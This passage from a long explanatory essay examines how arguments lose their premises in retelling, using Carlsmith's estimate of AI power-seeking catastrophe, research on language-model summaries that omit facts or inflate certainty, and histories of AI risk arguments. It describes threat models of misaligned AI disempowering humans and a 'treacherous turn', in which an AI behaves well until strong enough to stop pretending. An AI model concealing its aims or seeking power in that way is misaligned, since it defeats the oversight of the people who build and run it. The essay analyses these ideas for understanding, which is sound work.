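Current evidence suggests that asking someone to explain Carlsmith's argument will probably make her less confident that she understands it, but gives little reason to expect a change in how dangerous she thinks AI is. If her opinion doesn't change, she may be stubborn, but it would also make sense if her opinion never depended on being able to explain the argument, for example because she took it from someone she trusts.

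### What happens when one premise changes

Suppose that researchers discover a cheap and reliable way to train capable AI systems that never seek power against their makers' wishes. In Carlsmith's argument this bears mainly on the third premise, about the difficulty of building safe systems, which he put at 40 percent. If the discovery lowers it to 10 percent and leaves the other figures alone, the product becomes

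0.65 × 0.80 × 0.10 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.013.

The total has fallen from about 5.1 percent to 1.3 percent. Someone who remembers only "about 5 percent" can't make this revision. She may sense that the news is good, but she can't tell whether her estimate should fall to 4 percent or to 0.1 percent. To update the total, she has to divide it by the old figure for the premise and multiply by the new one, and she doesn't have the old figure.

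An on-line opinion has the same weakness. Each new fact can easily push it up or down a little, but undoing the effect of a retracted fact is much harder, because the person has to know how far that fact had pushed the opinion. The firefighter students had this problem too, although they had read the evidence only minutes earlier.

Readers who have the premises can also see which discoveries would matter most. The next table gives Carlsmith's total if the probability of one premise fell to 10 percent or rose to 100 percent while the others stayed the same.

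| Premise | Carlsmith's figure | Total if it fell to 10% | Total if it became certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems possible and affordable | 65% | 0.8% | 7.9% |
| 2. Strong incentives | 80% | 0.6% | 6.4% |
| 3. Safe systems much harder to build | 40% | 1.3% | 12.8% |
| 4. Trillion-dollar damage | 65% | 0.8% | 7.9% |
| 5. Permanent disempowerment | 40% | 1.3% | 12.8% |
| 6. This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 0.5% | 5.4% |

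Proving the third or fifth premise would multiply the overall probability by two and a half, while proving the sixth would barely change it, because Carlsmith was already almost sure that premise was true. A reader with the whole list can see that a breakthrough in training safe systems deserves more attention than a philosophical paper on whether losing control would be so bad, unless the paper gives strong reasons to think it wouldn't.

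She can also tell when a finding is irrelevant. If philosophers proved that machines can never be conscious, none of the six premises would be affected, because an APS system doesn't have to be conscious. Someone who has only the conclusion might easily take the proof as a reason to relax. If she also had the single reason that power helps with almost any goal, she could see why the training method is relevant and consciousness isn't, although she still couldn't say how far the total should fall.

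These calculations are simpler than a real revision would be. A discovery about training might also change the fourth premise, because whatever makes safe systems easier to build could make the remaining unsafe ones easier to catch. The revised 1.3 percent is also only a lower bound, like Carlsmith's original product. A reader still has to work through these complications herself, but she can start from the list.

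Someone without the list of premises can wait for Carlsmith to change his estimate. He did so in 2022, and a reader who followed him closely could have copied the new number. This works as long as the expert still follows the question and the reader hears about the change. If she has forgotten whose estimate it was, she won't know whom to follow.

### Whether people have to keep their reasons

Gilbert Harman, a philosopher who wrote about how people should revise their beliefs, held that people need not keep track of their original reasons, though the psychological results can make forgetting them seem wrong. Human memory is limited, and trying to store the grounds for every belief would fill the mind with clutter. In his view, a person can reasonably keep a belief until she has a positive reason to doubt it.

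Any stricter rule would make ordinary life hard to manage. Most people can't say how they learned that Canberra is the capital of Australia, and it would be silly for them to stop believing it. But nobody disputes that fact and anyone can look it up, so a person who had learned the wrong capital would soon find out. An estimate of the likelihood of catastrophe by 2070 can't be checked this way, so a mistake in the forgotten reasoning behind it could last for decades.

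Harman agreed that a person should give up a belief if she comes to think that her reasons for it were no good. But she first has to recognise them as her reasons. If she learns that a newspaper has retracted an article, but no longer knows that her belief came from it, she will keep the belief. She isn't irrational under Harman's rule, but her error remains, and anyone who wants people's beliefs to track the evidence may feel that the rule excuses too much.

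Alvin Goldman used forgotten evidence to argue against the idea that a belief is justified only by what a person can call to mind at the moment. Two colleagues might both believe that the risk is above 10 percent without remembering why. One read a careful report and checked its reasoning, while the other saw the figure in an anonymous advertisement. The first colleague's belief seems justified and the second's doesn't, although nothing they can now remember distinguishes them. If so, justification depends partly on how a belief was formed, and the first colleague can be justified even though she has no reasons to offer the second.

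### Relying on someone else's reasons

Many people who believe a conclusion never knew the reasons for it, and John Hardwig argued that this can be rational too. A patient who takes her doctor's advice has good reason to think the doctor has good reasons, even if she couldn't state them. Working everything out alone would often lead her to worse beliefs, because she lacks the training and the time. The people who accepted "yes" in the Linda puzzle because the experimenters told them so relied on others in a similar way, and they were right.

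Scientists also rely on other people for parts of an argument. Keil (2010), in *The Feasibility of Folk Science*, describes laypeople's explanations as coarse and full of gaps, but adds that scientists may not be so different. In his view, science succeeds because scientists learn to use other people's understanding. *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* (2009) raises the possibility that scientists, too, overestimate how well they understand explanations. So relying on others for part of an argument is not, by itself, much of a fault.

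A person who has lost the argument for a conclusion needs some ability to choose whom to believe. Keil (2003) argues in *Folkscience* that people have a rough framework of expectations about how things work, and supplement it by judging and relying on what other people know. Goldman discusses how a novice can choose between two experts who disagree. The novice can ask whether other experts agree with one of them, look for signs of bias, and check how often each has been right before.

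The last check is the most useful, but it is barely available for Carlsmith's conclusion. Anyone can compare a weather forecaster's hundreds of predictions with the weather, but nobody can check a forecast of a catastrophe by 2070 in time to act on it. Agreement among experts is easier to observe but harder to interpret, because ten experts who reached the same view separately offer much more support than ten who all read the same report. A novice who can't see their reasons may not be able to tell these cases apart. If she knew that two of them relied on instrumental convergence, for example, she would know that a good objection to it could undermine both experts' arguments.

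### The road to Larissa

In Plato's *Meno*, Socrates says that a traveler with a true opinion about which road leads to Larissa, a city in Thessaly, will arrive just as surely as someone who knows the way. He argues that knowledge is still worth more because people tend to lose a true opinion unless they work out the reason for it.

In O'Madagain and Tomasello's version of the example, the road is the right one because Larissa lies to the north. A traveller who knows this can lose the path in a wood and still find his way by heading north. A traveller who knows only which road to take is just as well off until he strays from it. Understanding therefore shows its value only when something goes wrong, which may be why people so seldom notice that they lack it.

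Their example of an apprentice arrow-maker shows how the wrong reason can do harm. She has watched adults bind the shaft below the arrowhead with sinew, and she assumes that the sinew holds the head on, but its main purpose is to stop the shaft from splitting. While she has sinew, her mistake makes no difference. When she runs out, she fits a copper ring that holds the head firmly, but the shaft splits the first time the arrow hits something. If she had known the real reason, she could have used a strip of cloth.

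People can also get by for generations without such reasons. O'Madagain and Tomasello mention communities that prepare manioc, a root crop, in several steps that they can't explain. Following the recipe is enough while the plants and the methods stay the same. Someone who understood a little and skipped a step that seemed pointless could do worse than someone who followed the recipe blindly. So a person who doesn't understand a rule sometimes has good reason to follow it unchanged.

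Carlsmith writes about AI, which changes quickly and, unlike an old recipe, has no long record of successful practice behind it. O'Madagain and Tomasello also point out that testing some methods would do too much damage. The most convincing test of a knot for tying up canoes would be a storm that carries off every canoe tied with a bad one, and a village may not be able to withstand that loss. Judging the knot by the reasons behind it puts no canoes at risk. The same consideration applies even more strongly to claims about an existential catastrophe.

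The firefighter experiments complicate Plato's answer, however. Working out a reason does seem to tie an opinion down, but it can tie down a false opinion too. The students who wrote explanations held more firmly to whichever belief they had been given. A reason helps people correct a mistake only if it is true or they are willing to check it against independent evidence.

### Being justified and being able to answer

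Separating having a justified belief from being able to evaluate or defend it makes much of this dispute easier to settle. Harman, Hardwig and Goldman mainly help to show how a person can be justified without having her reasons at hand. Plato's example of the traveller shows that the same person may be unable to evaluate or defend her belief.

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transmission and Transmission Failure in Epistemology*, an argument transmits justification when its conclusion is justified because its premises are. If a man counts 25 people in a room, his count justifies him in concluding that there are fewer than 100. The same argument doesn't justify that conclusion for someone who has heard it but has no grounds for believing the count, so whether an argument can justify its conclusion depends on who is using it.

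Even when a retelling preserves all six of Carlsmith's premises, a listener who hears no reasons for them has to take each one on trust. She can still do much more than someone who knows only the conclusion, because she can disagree with one premise, accept the others, and revise the overall estimate. But to judge the third premise without relying on Carlsmith, she would need to know something about how people train AI systems.

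Some philosophers also hold that an argument can justify a conclusion even when it can't resolve doubt about it. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, a father at the zoo tells his son that an animal is a zebra. The boy asks how he knows it isn't a disguised mule. The father replies that it is a zebra, and therefore not a mule. He may have been justified in believing it was a zebra, since it looked like one and zoos keep zebras. But his reply is useless to the boy, because a disguised mule would look the same.

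A person who believes Carlsmith's conclusion on good authority is in a similar position when she meets Thorstad's objection that power may be useful for an agent's goals without the agent pursuing it. She can answer that Carlsmith is careful and has probably considered this. That may be a fair reason to keep her belief until she knows more, but it gives Thorstad no reason to change his mind and doesn't help her see whether he is right. The firefighter students, by contrast, could have defended their beliefs at some length, with vivid examples, although the only evidence they had received was invented.

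## Language models that summarise and retell arguments

People increasingly use language models to summarise scientific articles, news and medical reports, as Belem, Wu and colleagues note in *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026). Someone may therefore first read a long argument such as Carlsmith's as a few paragraphs written by a model. Models also make retelling chains easier to run. Claidière and colleagues needed 423 people for four chains of eight generations, whereas a researcher can run 100 chains of 100 steps by sending a model the same instruction 10,000 times.

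Someone who reads a model's summary can usually open the original or ask the model for a missing step, whereas the participants in Bartlett's chains saw only the previous version. A summary may leave out premises because it is too short, as when an argument with six premises is reduced to one sentence, or because the model used the space for something else. When one model works from another's output, each pass can also introduce mistakes that carry over into the next.

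### What a summary leaves out when it has room

In *ARC*, Elaraby and Litman (2025) measured what models leave out when length is not the main obstacle. They asked eight models to summarise 1,049 Canadian court decisions at the same length as a human-written summary. Annotators had labelled the sentences that state an issue (the legal question), a reason or a conclusion (the ruling). These sentences made up less than 8 percent of the decisions but about two thirds of the human summaries.

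A separate model split each important sentence into small facts, and a judge model marked each fact as present in the summary, missing or misrepresented. A sentence's score is the share of its facts that the summary gets right:

coverage of a sentence = facts correctly covered / facts in the sentence

A summary's score is the average over all the important sentences. On a subset of 100 decisions, the best model scored 0.68. The human summaries scored 0.99, but largely because those same summaries were used to decide which sentences were important.

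The best model left out about 36 percent of the facts and misrepresented 2 percent. For every model, omissions outnumbered misrepresentations by at least eight to one. The models also covered conclusions better than issues or reasons. They still did so when Elaraby and Litman compared sentences of similar length, and when they looked only at decisions with nearly all the labelled sentences near one end. The second check addresses position, which could have explained the difference because rulings tend to come near the end of a decision and the models drew heavily on the beginning and end of each text.

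The opposite happened in the medical retelling chains, where the conclusion degraded most. The medical conclusions may simply have been harder to retell. A ruling that divides the fault for a car accident 10 to 90 is easy to copy, while the result of a study of coffee drinkers depends on a statistical adjustment.

Asking for the key arguments helped little. Elaraby and Litman tried it with four of the models, and only two did better on the court decisions, by a modest amount. All eight models were small and dated from 2024 or earlier, with 1 to 14 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Larger models generally omitted less, so a current one might do considerably better.

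*SciZoom* (2026), a benchmark for summarising scientific papers at several lengths, also suggests that omission is a bigger problem than contradiction. Its shorter summaries followed from the longer ones in over 89 percent of cases and contradicted them in fewer than 0.4 percent. But this test does not detect missing premises, so a one-line summary that gives only a paper's conclusion would easily pass.

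No study appears to have directly tested whether a summary keeps the particular premises its conclusion depends on. Elaraby and Litman's score comes close, but it gives every important sentence the same weight. If one summary of Carlsmith's argument omits only his third premise, about the difficulty of building safe systems, and another omits only the sixth, that permanent disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe, each covers five of the six premises and scores 0.83. But a reader who multiplies the five remaining probabilities is in effect treating the missing premise as certain. As calculated earlier, this raises Carlsmith's total far more for the third premise than for the sixth, so the first summary is much more misleading even though the two scores are equal.

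### Conclusions that become broader or more certain

A summary can keep the conclusion and still change it. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the originals, which were 200 abstracts and 100 full medical articles. They counted a conclusion as broad if it did at least one of three things:

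- It described a whole category of people or things without saying how many ("parental warmth is protective").
- It put a result in the present tense.
- It recommended an action.

One study reported that the diabetes drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, most of whom were, or may have been, on other treatment too. A language model's summary called the drug an effective and safe option for young people with the disease. The summary omits the 26-week duration and the placebo comparison, so a doctor reading it can't tell what the evidence covers.

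Twenty of the 100 medical abstracts had a broad conclusion. The table shows how often the models' summaries of the abstracts had one, after a simple request and after one that told the model not to introduce inaccuracies.

| | Simple request | Request to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34% | 46% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 56% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |
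| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |

Asking for accuracy made the summaries worse for every model in the table except Claude. Peters and Chin-Yee report that the Claude models' summaries did not differ significantly from the originals. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which they tested only with the simple request, produced broad conclusions in 40 percent of its summaries, twice the rate in the abstracts.

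For the full articles, they also compared three of the models with human summaries from *NEJM Journal Watch*, in which experts summarise medical research for doctors. In their abstract, they describe the models' summaries as nearly five times more likely to contain broad generalisations, but this figure is an odds ratio (4.85), which makes the difference sound larger than it is. If 40 percent of the human summaries had a broad conclusion (an invented figure), an odds ratio of 4.85 would mean that about 76 percent of the models' summaries did, nearly double. The gap is still large, but people who write to attract attention to a study, such as those in a university press office, might overgeneralise at least as much as the models.

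The measure is also strict, since it counts changing "did not" to "does not" in a finding about coffee and heartbeats as broadening the conclusion, though few readers would be misled. Peters and Chin-Yee collected the last of their summaries in March 2025, so the percentages apply to models that companies have since replaced.

More recent models still change how certain a claim sounds. Belem and colleagues tested five models, including versions of Gemini 3.1, GPT-5.4 and Claude 4.5, on single sentences, so length was hardly a factor. When the models paraphrased scientific findings, 38 to 64 percent of their sentences were noticeably more or less certain than the originals, and most models raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. In one radiology report, a lung disease was one possible explanation for what the scan showed, but the paraphrase gave it as the cause.

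Another model judged which sentence sounded more certain. The 129 people who checked its work agreed with each other only weakly, but the model matched their average opinion better than a typical person did. That makes it a reasonable judge of such an imprecise quality, though the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain.

A summary could keep all six premises of Carlsmith's argument and still distort it by removing their qualifications. For example, changing "It may be much harder to build safe systems" to "it is much harder to build safe systems" keeps the topic and nearly all the words. Making this change to every premise would turn a risk of about 5 percent into a prediction of catastrophe.

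### A hundred passes through a model

Perez, Léger and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, had models pass human-written texts along a chain and looked for attractors, the forms that texts settle into from many different starting points. Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, used chains to study factual errors. They had models translate English texts of 100 to 200 words (news articles, book summaries and film scripts) into another language and back, 100 times. The main models were Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, with Gemma-2-9B added in some chains.

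One news item was about a lorry driver who was fined after slabs fell off his lorry and wrecked a £50,000 car. After the item had been translated into Thai and back ten times, the story was that a bus had been fined. After 100 times, it was that a small car had received $50,000 in compensation for hitting a rock.

Mohamed and colleagues used five measures of how closely the wording or meaning still matched the original, and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet check individual facts against it. Texts that went through French, German or Dutch stayed much closer to the original than those that went through Thai. In chains that used both French and Thai and alternated between models at random, the factual score fell to about 6 percent by the tenth round and 4 percent by the hundredth.

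The rephrasing chains are more relevant than the translation chains because arguments aren't usually translated through Thai before reaching English readers. The researchers told models to reword 30 news articles while preserving their full meaning. The wording drifted quickly, while factual accuracy declined more steadily and had not clearly levelled off after 100 passes. Since the models were told to keep everything, these losses came from accumulated mistakes, not from a decision about what mattered. Stricter instructions reduced the damage in the translation chains.

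In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) instead told a newer model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, to share the important parts of a text with the next AI agent. They ran 100 chains of 100 steps on an invented news article about a city's plan to renovate its libraries, and tracked 26 details. On average, about nine survived, and the article shrank from 195 words to about 50, although they had set no length limit.

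Most of the loss came in the first 20 passes, after which the text barely changed. The model seems to have cut the article down to what it treated as essential, then copied that. If every detail had instead had a 90 percent chance of surviving each pass, as in the earlier example of erosion, almost nothing would have been left after 100 passes. A final instruction to write for a human reader restored almost none of the lost detail.

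In the article's one real argument, a councillor opposes the plan because he thinks the schedule is unrealistic and the cost is likely to rise, and he points to a parks project that went 40 percent over budget. Percentages, quotations, claims and hedges were among the details that disappeared fastest, and fewer than a quarter of each survived. The city's name survived in every chain. Someone who read only the last retelling would probably learn that the city is spending $4.7 million on libraries, but not why anyone voted against it.

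In another experiment, the text contained four arguments about a public dispute. Two were strong and two were weak, judged by how readily they come to mind and persuade people. After 100 passes, the strong arguments kept 25 percent of their key ideas and the weak ones kept 14 percent. An environmental argument for building apartments kept 34 percent when it was the only argument in the text, but 14 percent when it appeared with the others. With just eight arguments on two topics, Ghafouri and Ferrara could not reliably show that weak arguments lose more than strong ones when they appear with others. The arguments were also separate, so losing one left the others intact. If models treat premises the same way, they could drop an unexciting premise even though the conclusion needs it.

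In their chains, ten texts about artificial sweeteners, from very tentative to absurdly confident, all moved towards the same moderate tone, so the most confident texts became less certain. In Belem and colleagues' medical chains, a Claude 4.5 model had raised the certainty of 20 percent of the sentences after one paraphrase and 40 percent after five. With scientific findings, most of the change came in the first paraphrase. These results fit the sweetener results better than they first seem to, because half of the medical sentences were chosen for containing a hedge or similar marker, and a cautious sentence has more room to become confident.

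The studies disagree about temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is. Mohamed and colleagues found that factual accuracy stabilised after the first two rounds with the temperature near zero, but kept falling at 1.0. Peters and Chin-Yee likewise found that the odds of a broad conclusion were 76 percent lower at zero than at 0.7. But Belem and colleagues found more distortion of certainty when the model always chose the most likely next word, which is equivalent to a temperature of zero. Perhaps the most likely wording keeps the facts steady but is also more confident than the original. For now, lowering the temperature is a sensible way to avoid invented details, but it does not reliably preserve hedges such as "may".

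### Asking for the missing steps

A reader who notices a gap in a summary of Carlsmith's report can ask a language model why anyone would build such dangerous systems. If the model has the report, it can look up his second premise and the reasons for it. If it has only the summary, it may still produce a sensible answer about profits and competition, but the answer will be a reconstruction, and the reader can't tell it from Carlsmith's own reasons without checking the report.

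A reader also has to notice a gap in a summary before she can ask about it. Ghafouri and Ferrara gave people either original texts or versions that had been retold 100 times, with about 200 participants for each type of content. People rated the retold versions as more credible and polished, but they remembered the facts less well and found the text less balanced. A smooth summary may therefore make readers less likely to ask the questions that would fill the gap.

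AI agents can also lose access to the original when they hand work to one another. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) compares chains of agents with a single agent that keeps its memory, on tasks scored out of five. With GPT-6 Astra, the chains averaged 4.12 in the later rounds and the single agent 4.57, while agents with neither handovers nor memory averaged 2.21. Handing over therefore lost about a fifth of the benefit of memory with this model, and two fifths with the weaker GPT-5.6 Terra. The results show that even a very capable current model does worse when it has to rely on a predecessor's account instead of its own memory, although the study tested tasks rather than arguments.

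A summary can keep a statement but lose its function. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, studied requirements that an agent has to meet before it acts. After compression, a requirement often became a caveat that the next agent could mention and then ignore. When the researchers passed on each requirement's status directly, all the requirements survived. Something similar could happen to Carlsmith's third premise if a summary said that "some researchers also worry that safe systems may be hard to build". Someone checking the summary against a list of premises would find it there, but a reader couldn't tell that the rest of the argument depends on it.

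## What the written record shows about AI risk arguments

In the chain experiments, researchers chose the text and controlled who saw it. Arguments about AI risk have spread without such control, mostly through books, news articles and online forums. Many of the original texts survive, so anyone can compare a retelling with its source. Some of the people who first made these arguments worried that the reasoning would be lost in retelling. They belonged to the overlapping communities of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time, and LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI.

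### Five words for thousands of people

In 2019 Raymond Arnold, who writes on LessWrong, proposed that the size of a group limits how complicated a message it can act on together. His post *You Get About Five Words* starts with a single conversation partner. Someone who talks for three hours every workday at 100 words a minute gets through about 4.3 million words in a year, and can clear up confusions along the way. The amount shrinks as the group grows:

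| People to coordinate | What they can act on together |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4.3 million words a year |
| 10 | About 200,000 words, or a few books |
| 100 | Several blog posts |
| 1,000 | One blog post |
| Thousands | About five words |

Arnold warned at the top of the post that he had made up the numbers or sourced them poorly, and he asked readers to take it "seriously but not literally".

The limit applies to what the members of a group have in common. Each of Arnold's 100 people may read several books, but they won't all read the same ones. If everyone in a movement reads ten posts chosen at random from 200, any two members will share half a post on average, and there will almost certainly be no post that all of them have read. A speaker therefore can't assume that the whole group knows any particular post, even though each member knows a fair amount.

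Even if everyone could read the original, which people in a retelling chain can't, the group would still have to rely on whatever its least attentive members had picked up. Someone who knows all of Carlsmith's premises can't appeal to them with an audience that has heard only the conclusion.

The post's numbers are poorly supported. It first appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum as *You have four words*, and a critic there asked what happens with 100,000 people, since a message can't be shorter than one word. The critic also pointed out that millions of people have read the Harry Potter books. Another reader thought that at least 1,000 effective altruists had read a book's worth of the same material. Arnold later guessed that the limit was between two and seven words, because working memory holds about four to seven chunks. But a chunk can be any idea a person already knows well, and working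 memory limits what she can hold in mind at once, not what she can learn over several years. Religious congregations share very long texts by reading them together on a schedule.

In later comments, he makes the more plausible claim that if writers don't decide how to shorten a message, other people will, and they may distort it. His example is the slogan "EA is Talent Constrained", which condensed some nuanced articles. He says that even effective altruists, who had an obvious interest in the articles and easy access to them, misinterpreted it.

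One reader of the LessWrong version described choosing the few words in advance, which for the pandemic were "Outside, social distance, wear mask." This reader thought the hard part was building larger ideas that short labels could stand in for when necessary. The pandemic label does this quite well, because a listener can act on it and probably guess that it has to do with the air people breathe. A commenter on the other forum offered the four-word message "AI will kill us", from which a listener can't work out what to do or guess the reason.

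### Earning to give

*The fidelity model of spreading ideas* (Vaughan 2017), written for the Centre for Effective Altruism, compares ways of spreading ideas by their fidelity, meaning how accurately they preserve the original. Vaughan rates whispering a message down a line of people as low fidelity and forwarding an email as almost perfect. For more complicated ideas, Vaughan considers how many ideas a channel can carry, how deeply it can cover them, whether the audience can respond, and whether the setting makes people willing to change their minds. A heated political argument on Twitter fails on all four counts, while a long private conversation does well.

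Vaughan's main example is earning to give, the idea that some people can do more good by taking a well-paid job and donating much of the salary than by working for a charity. The philosopher William MacAskill set out the reasoning in a 15-page journal paper. The reasoning involves replaceability (what would happen if someone else took the job), comparative advantage (what a person does better than the alternatives) and career capital (the skills and contacts a job provides). He and others then gave simpler versions to the press, and the headlines included "Join Wall Street. Save the world."

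That headline keeps the advice but drops the comparison behind it, so it gives readers no answer to the objection that banks do harm. Someone who knows about replaceability can answer that the bank will fill the job anyway, so what matters is the difference between her and the person who would otherwise get it, including what each would do with the salary. She can also see where this answer fails, for instance if she would be far better than the next candidate at something harmful.

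Comparing a headline with a journal paper exaggerates the loss, however, because each headline had an article underneath. Vaughan says the articles varied in how accurately they conveyed the idea, and none came close to the paper, but they probably reached many orders of magnitude more people. If an article had a million readers and one in a thousand looked up the full reasoning (both figures are invented), 1,000 people would have learned the argument, which may be more than would have learned it from the paper alone.

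Whether that is worth it depends on how much harm the other 999,000 misunderstandings do. Vaughan feared the harm could last. In a model by Owen Cotton-Barratt, publicity that makes people aware of an idea without making them like it can win some supporters quickly but reduce the number who might ever accept it. This gave the Centre one reason to be sceptical of the mass media and to prefer channels such as conferences. The argument depends on the assumption that many people would like effective altruism if they understood it properly. Vaughan states this assumption but gives no evidence for it.

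### What the paperclips were for

The best-known thought experiment about AI risk features a machine that turns the world into paperclips. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), first mentioned it on a mailing list, according to LessWrong's wiki. The wiki entry, *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")*, describes two lessons that people have drawn from it:

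- People tell an AI to make paperclips, and it does exactly that, at the cost of everything else. This is an *outer alignment* failure, in which the designers give the AI the wrong goal.
- People give the AI some other goal, but its internal processes settle on one that looks completely arbitrary to them. This is an *inner alignment* failure.

Many readers understood the story in the first way. Yudkowsky has since said that he meant the second.

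The difference affects which objections work. A listener can object to the first version by saying that nobody would give a powerful machine such a silly instruction, or that a more careful instruction would solve the problem. Neither objection works against the second version, where the AI's goal isn't the one people asked for. The second version is also more directly relevant to the hard part of Carlsmith's argument, the difficulty of building safe systems. Someone who knows only the first version could reject it for a good reason and wrongly believe she had answered the second as well.

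The image has survived very well, probably because it is complete without an account of where the goal came from. Each teller can supply that step, and a badly worded order is the easiest one to supply because most people know stories about wishes granted too literally, while few have seen a training process produce a goal nobody wanted. Bartlett's participants filled the gaps in their folk tales in much the same way.

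LessWrong tried to fix the problem by renaming the machine a "squiggle maximizer", after tiny molecular shapes that nobody would deliberately ask it to make. The old name persisted, and LessWrong's wiki entry lists posts from 2025 with "Paperclip Maximizer" in the title. The entry's main text also still leans towards the first lesson. It explains that the AI destroys what people value because those things "are not specified as goals", and concludes that a safe AI would need human values programmed into it, or the ability and the goal to infer them.

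Another retelling, *The flaw in the paperclip maximizer thought experiment*, reports that Yudkowsky regrets his original formulation because it led to the distorted version. It also warns that no request for ten paperclips can be worded precisely enough to avoid a massacre. That may well be the intended lesson, since the problem is no longer how the request is worded, but somebody in the example still asks for paperclips.

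Most of the evidence that the meaning changed is Yudkowsky's own account, which he gave years after he invented the example. People can unknowingly reconstruct their memories of what they meant, as they can any other memory. The short version of the story also fits both lessons, so the missing step may never have been in the version that spread.

### The same worry with different premises

People can also keep a worry and replace the argument for it. Tom Adamczewski (2019), in *A shift in arguments for AI risk*, compared recent arguments with the one in *Superintelligence*, a 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. On Adamczewski's reading, the book assumes a discontinuity, meaning that superintelligent AI will probably arrive through a sudden jump in one system's abilities instead of gradual progress. Three intermediate steps rely on this premise:

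- A single AI system could gain a *decisive strategic advantage*, enough power to overcome all opposition. To do that it has to be far ahead of every other AI system.
- People can't solve the alignment problem (making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend) by trial and error. A sudden jump leaves no series of slightly weaker systems to learn from.
- A *treacherous turn* is likely, in which an AI behaves well until it is strong enough to stop pretending. If progress were gradual, weaker systems would presumably try this too early and get caught.

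By 2019, Paul Christiano and Katja Grace were arguing that AI was a concern even without a sudden jump in its capabilities. In their account, AI systems with the wrong goals spread through the economy, and human values eventually lose their influence over the future. Other writers pointed to risks unrelated to alignment, including deliberate misuse, a greater chance of war between major powers, and competition that erodes what people value.

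The conclusion had changed as well. *Superintelligence* concludes that an existential catastrophe is likely. Adamczewski found that Christiano and Grace did not commit to whether the outcome they described would count as an existential risk, and he thought the other dangers would rarely be that large. "AI is dangerous" is a fair summary of all these arguments, but a person who remembers only that will not notice that the reasons have changed, or that some of the new ones support a milder claim.

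The newer arguments also tended to be less detailed, and Adamczewski often could not tell which argument motivated a particular person. One explanation is that people kept the conclusion and looked for new support, much as the firefighter students kept their beliefs after losing the evidence. LessWrong readers offered more charitable explanations. One suggested that many people were already worried about misuse in 2010, and that some of them had since come to be counted as part of the community. The same reader thought the break between old and new arguments was less sharp than it looked, because some early concerns never depended on a sudden jump, while the recent worry about arms races does depend on people expecting one.

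Another reader had the impression that many people who relied on the jump had always thought it less than 50 percent likely, but still worth preparing for. If a jump starts to look less probable, these people don't need a replacement argument, because they can worry somewhat less and keep preparing.

Comparing texts can't settle which explanation is right, because that depends on the order in which particular people changed their minds. Someone who accepted the gradual argument before giving up on the jump still had one of their two reasons to worry. Someone who gave up on the jump, stayed just as worried for a year and only then discovered the gradual argument is more like the students.

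The gradual argument is also open to an objection that the older one was not. If AI systems improve slowly, people might be able to correct the systems' goals while they are still weak. A commenter who raised this in the discussion was not reassured by it, because people might see the problem early and still find it hard to fix, and a slightly misaligned system might be useful enough to keep running. Someone who had learned the case for concern from *Superintelligence* would not have these replies ready, because the book's main scenario has hardly any early stage. Carlsmith had to take the objection seriously because he avoided relying on a sudden jump.

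### How often the reasons get lost

These three cases show that retellings of such arguments can lose or replace a step, but not how often this happens. People complain about retellings that go wrong and rarely mention faithful ones. Arnold, Vaughan and Yudkowsky were also defending ideas they thought others had misunderstood, which gave them a reason to remember the worst examples.

A researcher could get a better estimate from retellings that nobody had selected for being bad. The LessWrong page for *You Get About Five Words* already provides such a set, listing dozens of later posts and comments that link to it, dated from 2019 to 2026. A researcher could quickly count how many mention the number five and how many of those add that Arnold made it up. The result would probably overstate how often retellings in general keep that caveat, because everyone on the list had easy access to the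 original.

Participants in the retelling chains could not look up the original. Outside the laboratory, a person who reads "Join Wall Street" can look up MacAskill's paper, and someone puzzled by the paperclip story can find Yudkowsky's correction in a few minutes. But a reader who thinks the story is about a careless instruction already has a version that makes sense, so she is unlikely to check it.

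### Statements that leave out the reasons on purpose

Some texts never gave reasons for their conclusions. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit organisation, published a short statement about the risk of human extinction from AI, and many well-known researchers and public figures signed it. The statement can't have lost its premises in retelling, because the signatories did not have to agree on any. Both people who expected a sudden jump in AI's abilities and people who expected a slow loss of control could sign it.

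This is also why such statements are useful. If people had to agree on an argument before making a joint statement, the supporters of *Superintelligence* and the supporters of Christiano might still be debating discontinuities. An outsider can learn from the signatures that many informed people take the danger seriously, which she could not easily find out alone. That may be enough for a politician deciding whether to hold a hearing.

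Agreement on a one-sentence statement about AI risk is not enough for deciding what to do next. A signatory who fears misuse may want tight control over who can use powerful models, while one who fears misaligned goals may think the trusted users are in just as much danger. Because both signed, an outsider can easily think they agree about what will happen.

*Varieties of Doom* objects that people use the word "doom" for many outcomes, some less bad than death and some worse. The post accuses people of a "motte-and-bailey", defending a modest claim when challenged and returning to a bolder one afterwards, and says that this creates an "illusion of deeper agreement" for political purposes. That illusion can also arise without dishonesty. If a hundred people sign a sentence that each of them sincerely believes, readers may still assume that they all believe it for the same reason.

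A conclusion stated without its argument can also make people curious about the argument. *Review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* begins with the 2023 statement. The reviewer knew that respected researchers saw a significant risk of extinction, and looked forward to a new book that would explain why.

### A book with its conclusion on the cover

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. The title is six words long, close to what Arnold would allow for an audience of thousands. It gives no reasons, but it tells people what to avoid doing, which makes it more useful than "AI will kill us". The first of the book's three sections sets out the basic case.

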